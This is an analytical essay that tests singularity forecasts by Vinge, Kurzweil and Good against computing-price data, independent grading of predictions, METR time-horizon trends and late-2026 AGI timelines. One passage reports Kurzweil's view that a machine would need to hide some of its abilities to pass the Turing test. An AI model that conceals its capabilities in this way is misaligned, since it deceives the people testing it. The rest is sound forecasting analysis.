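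Vinge's 1993 paper contains two forecasts. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". In the main text, he noted the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year forecasts for thirty years, so he gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The thirty years ended in 2023, but it is hard to say whether the means existed by then. The second forecast is easier to check. Superhuman intelligence did not appear before 2005, and the forecast period runs until the end of 2030.

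Vinge also described what he expected to see if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, which would leave the computers of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Performance did not level off then, which is modest evidence in his favour, though his forecast could still fail in other ways.

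Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he repeated the date in 2005. He expects the Singularity "around 2045". He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on the 2029 date. The rules of the bet, which Kurzweil calls much more difficult than other versions of the test, require each judge to interview each candidate for two hours. GPT-4.5 has already passed an easier version. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time.

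Kurzweil thinks a program will have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test, since instantly solving any maths problem would reveal that it was a machine. He expects that by the time a machine passes, it will be far beyond the best humans in most fields. This makes the sixteen years between his two dates harder to explain, because such a machine would be much more capable than the hundred shoppers in his reply to the runaway AI argument.

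Kurzweil has kept both dates. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that he still stood by his decades-old forecast that human intelligence would grow up to a millionfold by 2045. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he also expects "longevity escape velocity" by 2032, from which point science would add at least a year of healthy life for every year a person lives. The scientists in Gefen's article were far from convinced. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published in November, Kurzweil describes machines as "a way of us expanding who we are" and gives no dates. He advises Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, so he has a professional interest in the merger he predicts.

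| Forecast | Made in | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: self-improving machines and explosive science | 1962 | 1978 | failed |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 1965 | by 2000 | did not happen |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 1993 | 2005–2030 | open |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2001 | 2023 | late |
| Kurzweil: machine passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | open under the rules of the bet |
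| Kurzweil: longevity escape velocity | 2026 | 2032 | open |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2005 | 2045 | open |

### The price of computing since 2005

The fourth row of the table comes from Kurzweil's most precise forecast, a formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers. It gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year. The result is 10⁻⁵ for 1900, or one calculation every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion for 2000. It reaches about 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, in 2023 and 10¹⁷ in 2026. According to The Singularity Is Near, a brain's worth of computing would cost one cent around 2037, and $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049.

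Kurzweil's own later data contradict the formula. It implies that computing per dollar grew about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but in his 2024 book he reports 11,200-fold growth, about a twentieth of that.

If the formula was right about 2005, then $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, the level the formula had predicted for 2019. This four-year delay, which seems minor for a forecast made so far ahead, grows if the doubling time stays at the sixteen months Kurzweil now reports instead of continuing to fall.

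| Computing power for $1,000 | Date by the formula | Date with sixteen-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain (10¹⁶) | 2023 | about 2029 |
| 100,000 human brains (10²¹) | 2037 | about 2051 |
| The formula's level for 2045 | 2045 | about 2066 |
| Ten billion human brains (10²⁶) | 2049 | about 2073 |

Kurzweil based the 2045 date largely on extrapolated hardware progress, so he needs a new argument for keeping it. He might point out that AI software has improved faster than he assumed, so people need less hardware for the same result. This would be reasonable, but 2045 would then be an estimate about software rather than the output of his formula.

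The gap also depends on what counts as a calculation, because the formula doesn't specify a numerical precision and modern chips are much faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599. The table divides Nvidia's figures for its peak speeds by the price of the card alone.

| Precision | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from the formula's 2023 value |
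|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5 × 10¹³ | about 200 times |
| 16-bit | 1 × 10¹⁴ | about 100 times |
| 8-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 26 times |
| 4-bit | 8 × 10¹⁴ | about 13 times |

Correcting for inflation since 2000 would nearly halve each shortfall. Even with 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values, the card misses the target. Its successor, the RTX 5090, came out in 2025 at $1,999 and offers almost the same 32-bit speed per dollar. It falls short of the formula's value for 2026 by a factor of about 2,000 at 32 bits and 130 at 4 bits.

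Epoch AI's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023) found that, at fixed precision, performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. At the faster rate, computing per dollar grows about 380-fold in eighteen years, far below Kurzweil's 11,200-fold. The difference may come mostly from the use of shorter numbers. Epoch AI found that moving from 32-bit numbers to specialised 16-bit circuits brought roughly another tenfold gain, and 8-bit numbers typically double the speed again. These are real gains for AI, which works well with imprecise arithmetic, but chip designers can't keep shortening numbers indefinitely, because each number needs at least one bit.

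Growth in the twenty years since 2005 was exponential at best, not double exponential as Kurzweil's formula predicted, and at fixed precision it was slower than the trend he reports.

### Two scores for the same predictions

Kurzweil's success rate on other subjects depends heavily on who grades his predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct gives a success rate of 86 percent.

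Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to score Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he recruited nine volunteers to rate a list of 172 statements about 2009 as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A little over 40 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true, and about as many were false or weakly false.

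Predictions that came true slightly late, which Kurzweil called "essentially correct", account for only 8 of his 86 percentage points. The rest of the gap must come from how each side divided the text into predictions and how generously it read vague wording. Armstrong's volunteers had less reason to be generous, although some statements received only a few ratings. Forty percent is still respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead, since most of them would have been false in 1999.

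Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong repeated the exercise with more volunteers and about a hundred statements. Roughly a quarter of the ratings were true or weakly true, and just over half were plainly false. For example, Kurzweil had expected keyboards to be rare by 2019, with people mostly using speech and gestures to control computers.

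Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were about habits and products rather than the underlying technology. Computers could recognise speech well by 2019, but people kept typing. A forecaster can be right about the price of computing and wrong about what people do with it, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 includes many claims about what people will do, such as connecting their brains to the cloud. His accuracy also fell from about 40 percent at ten years to 25 percent at twenty, which is a reason for caution about a forecast made forty years ahead. However, he has more often been too early than wrong about the direction of change, and some of his failed predictions for 2019, particularly about conversations with machines, came true within a few years.

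### How often trends jump

Kurzweil's smooth curves would be a poor guide if technologies often leapt ahead of their trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) looked for such leaps in 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each leap by how many years the previous trend would have taken to reach the same level. On at least one measure, ten events each equalled more than a hundred years of earlier progress. The first nuclear weapons brought thousands of years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The others include the first transatlantic telegraph and the George Washington Bridge, whose span was far longer than any before it.

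Large jumps happen, but they are rare. The true rate is probably lower than ten in 37 trends, because the researchers looked especially at cases where somebody already suspected a jump.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them very unlikely in computing. When a trend barely changes for centuries, one unusually ambitious project can equal a hundred years of progress. If performance doubles every sixteen months, a hundred years of progress is 75 doublings, an increase of more than a billion trillion times. Even a ten-year jump would require computing to suddenly become about 180 times cheaper. A technology could therefore change the world without counting as a jump by this measure.

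The survey is mainly relevant to the version of Good's argument in which the world goes almost directly from no useful machines to ultraintelligent ones. Judging by history, such a jump in level has a low starting probability. Good's texts more firmly support a different kind of break, a lasting change in the rate of progress. Recent measurements of what AI can do are the best place to look for one.

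### Time horizons

The best-known of these measurements is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR in March 2025. It compares AI systems with people by the length of the tasks they can do. METR first timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, from ones that take seconds to ones that take many hours. It then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

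P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty by the time a person needs, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes. It doesn't directly measure how well the model does work unlike the test tasks.

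In March 2025 the leading model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

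The two figures differ greatly, but they cover different periods and different tasks. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), allows a fairer comparison. It estimated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. Much of the speedup had therefore happened by the start of 2026, and the November figure is longer than the January figure for models released since 2024. METR changed the tasks between January and November, so this doesn't establish that progress slowed in 2026, but the estimated doubling time hasn't kept shrinking from one report to the next.

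### Feedback, money or a different test

The faster doubling may mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Good expected. Alternatively, companies may have put more resources into that development, as in the second feedback of Kurzweil's law, or the test may have changed.

The choice of test tasks affected the measured trend. For the January update, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the expanded set. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper although the models had not changed.

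Long tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and decided after this result that the guess had been much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, but it was measured on the new tasks, and comparing levels across versions of the test can easily mislead.

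The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that no person completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not rule out one bias that would affect the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks.

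A deeper problem is that equal steps in human time may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's revised estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of an hour in early 2025. Models passed through the easier range in those two years, so part of the fast growth in that period may be an effect of the scale, though the scale can't explain fast growth since then.

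Other tests make it unlikely that the whole speedup comes from METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools, though the data are too limited to show much. This pattern suggests that one cause is companies' increasing reliance on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that work. The method is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer.

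AI has made much less progress on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning fits Kurzweil's account quite well, because it is a new method in which companies invested heavily. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that spending on reinforcement learning could grow unusually fast only while it was a small part of total spending. Growth in time horizons should therefore slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share, in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure was still about tenfold a year, the rate given in the post, so the slowdown had not clearly begun.

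The timing is evidence that Good's feedback did not start the fast progress. Horizons were already doubling quickly in 2024 and 2025, but as late as February 2026 Claude led less than 1 percent of the research and development at Anthropic. The feedback better explains why progress stayed fast afterwards. Cotra interprets METR's study of Anthropic the same way, attributing the early progress to a mixture of causes and the current progress mainly to automation by AI.

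Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages to see whether it could become an explosion. More capable AI does more research work, this work increases total research effort, and the added effort makes AI more capable. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he did before. He argues that a doubling of the pace of progress rules out the most extreme claims about computing bottlenecks in the second stage, but that a shortage could still appear later. Some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, particularly through reinforcement learning, which is mild evidence that the third stage is strong. He concludes that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had believed, and that an explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely.

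Researchers could distinguish these explanations with better data. METR could measure the effect of the test by running the same models on the old and new tasks and comparing the growth rates over the same dates, as it did in January. Researchers would need each company's spending on training and experiments to isolate the effect of resources. Kurzweil's explanation is enough if progress slows and speeds up whenever the growth of computing power does. The most direct evidence on Good's feedback would come from an experiment in which a company withheld its best agents from randomly chosen research teams for several months while all teams kept the same computing power. If the feedback exists, each better model should also make the next one arrive sooner even with fixed computing power, but nobody has been able to observe that yet.

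Measuring horizons on real work would also help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison is rough, because Naam infers METR horizons from a general index of ability, and tasks inside a company are messier than a test. But the feedback works through real research, so slow growth there would matter more than fast growth on a benchmark.

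### Forecasts in late 2026

Prominent forecasters disagree by more than a decade, partly because they are forecasting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means an artificial general intelligence that can do the mental tasks people typically can. His argument is the closest to Kurzweil's. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg traced his long-held date of about 2028 to reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and to the exponential growth of computing power and data.

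In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is a much higher standard than Legg's. His forecast seems to be an expert's judgement of which abilities are still missing, since it comes with no trend line or growth model.

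Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI advanced so suddenly in mathematics. This is an argument by analogy, and its conclusion is important because progress in AI research would lead to further progress, which is the feedback Good described. The analogy is weakest for research that, unlike mathematics, has no quick and reliable way to check an answer.

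The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040. He had explained why in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), arguing that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back a software explosion and that many abilities people find easy remain hard for machines. Like Hanson, he treats AI as part of an economy whose slower parts limit the faster ones.

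The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of its research done by AI. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Todd uses Kurzweil's method to date the start of Good's intelligence explosion, but with a few months of data where Kurzweil had a century. He also assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which Erdil doubts.
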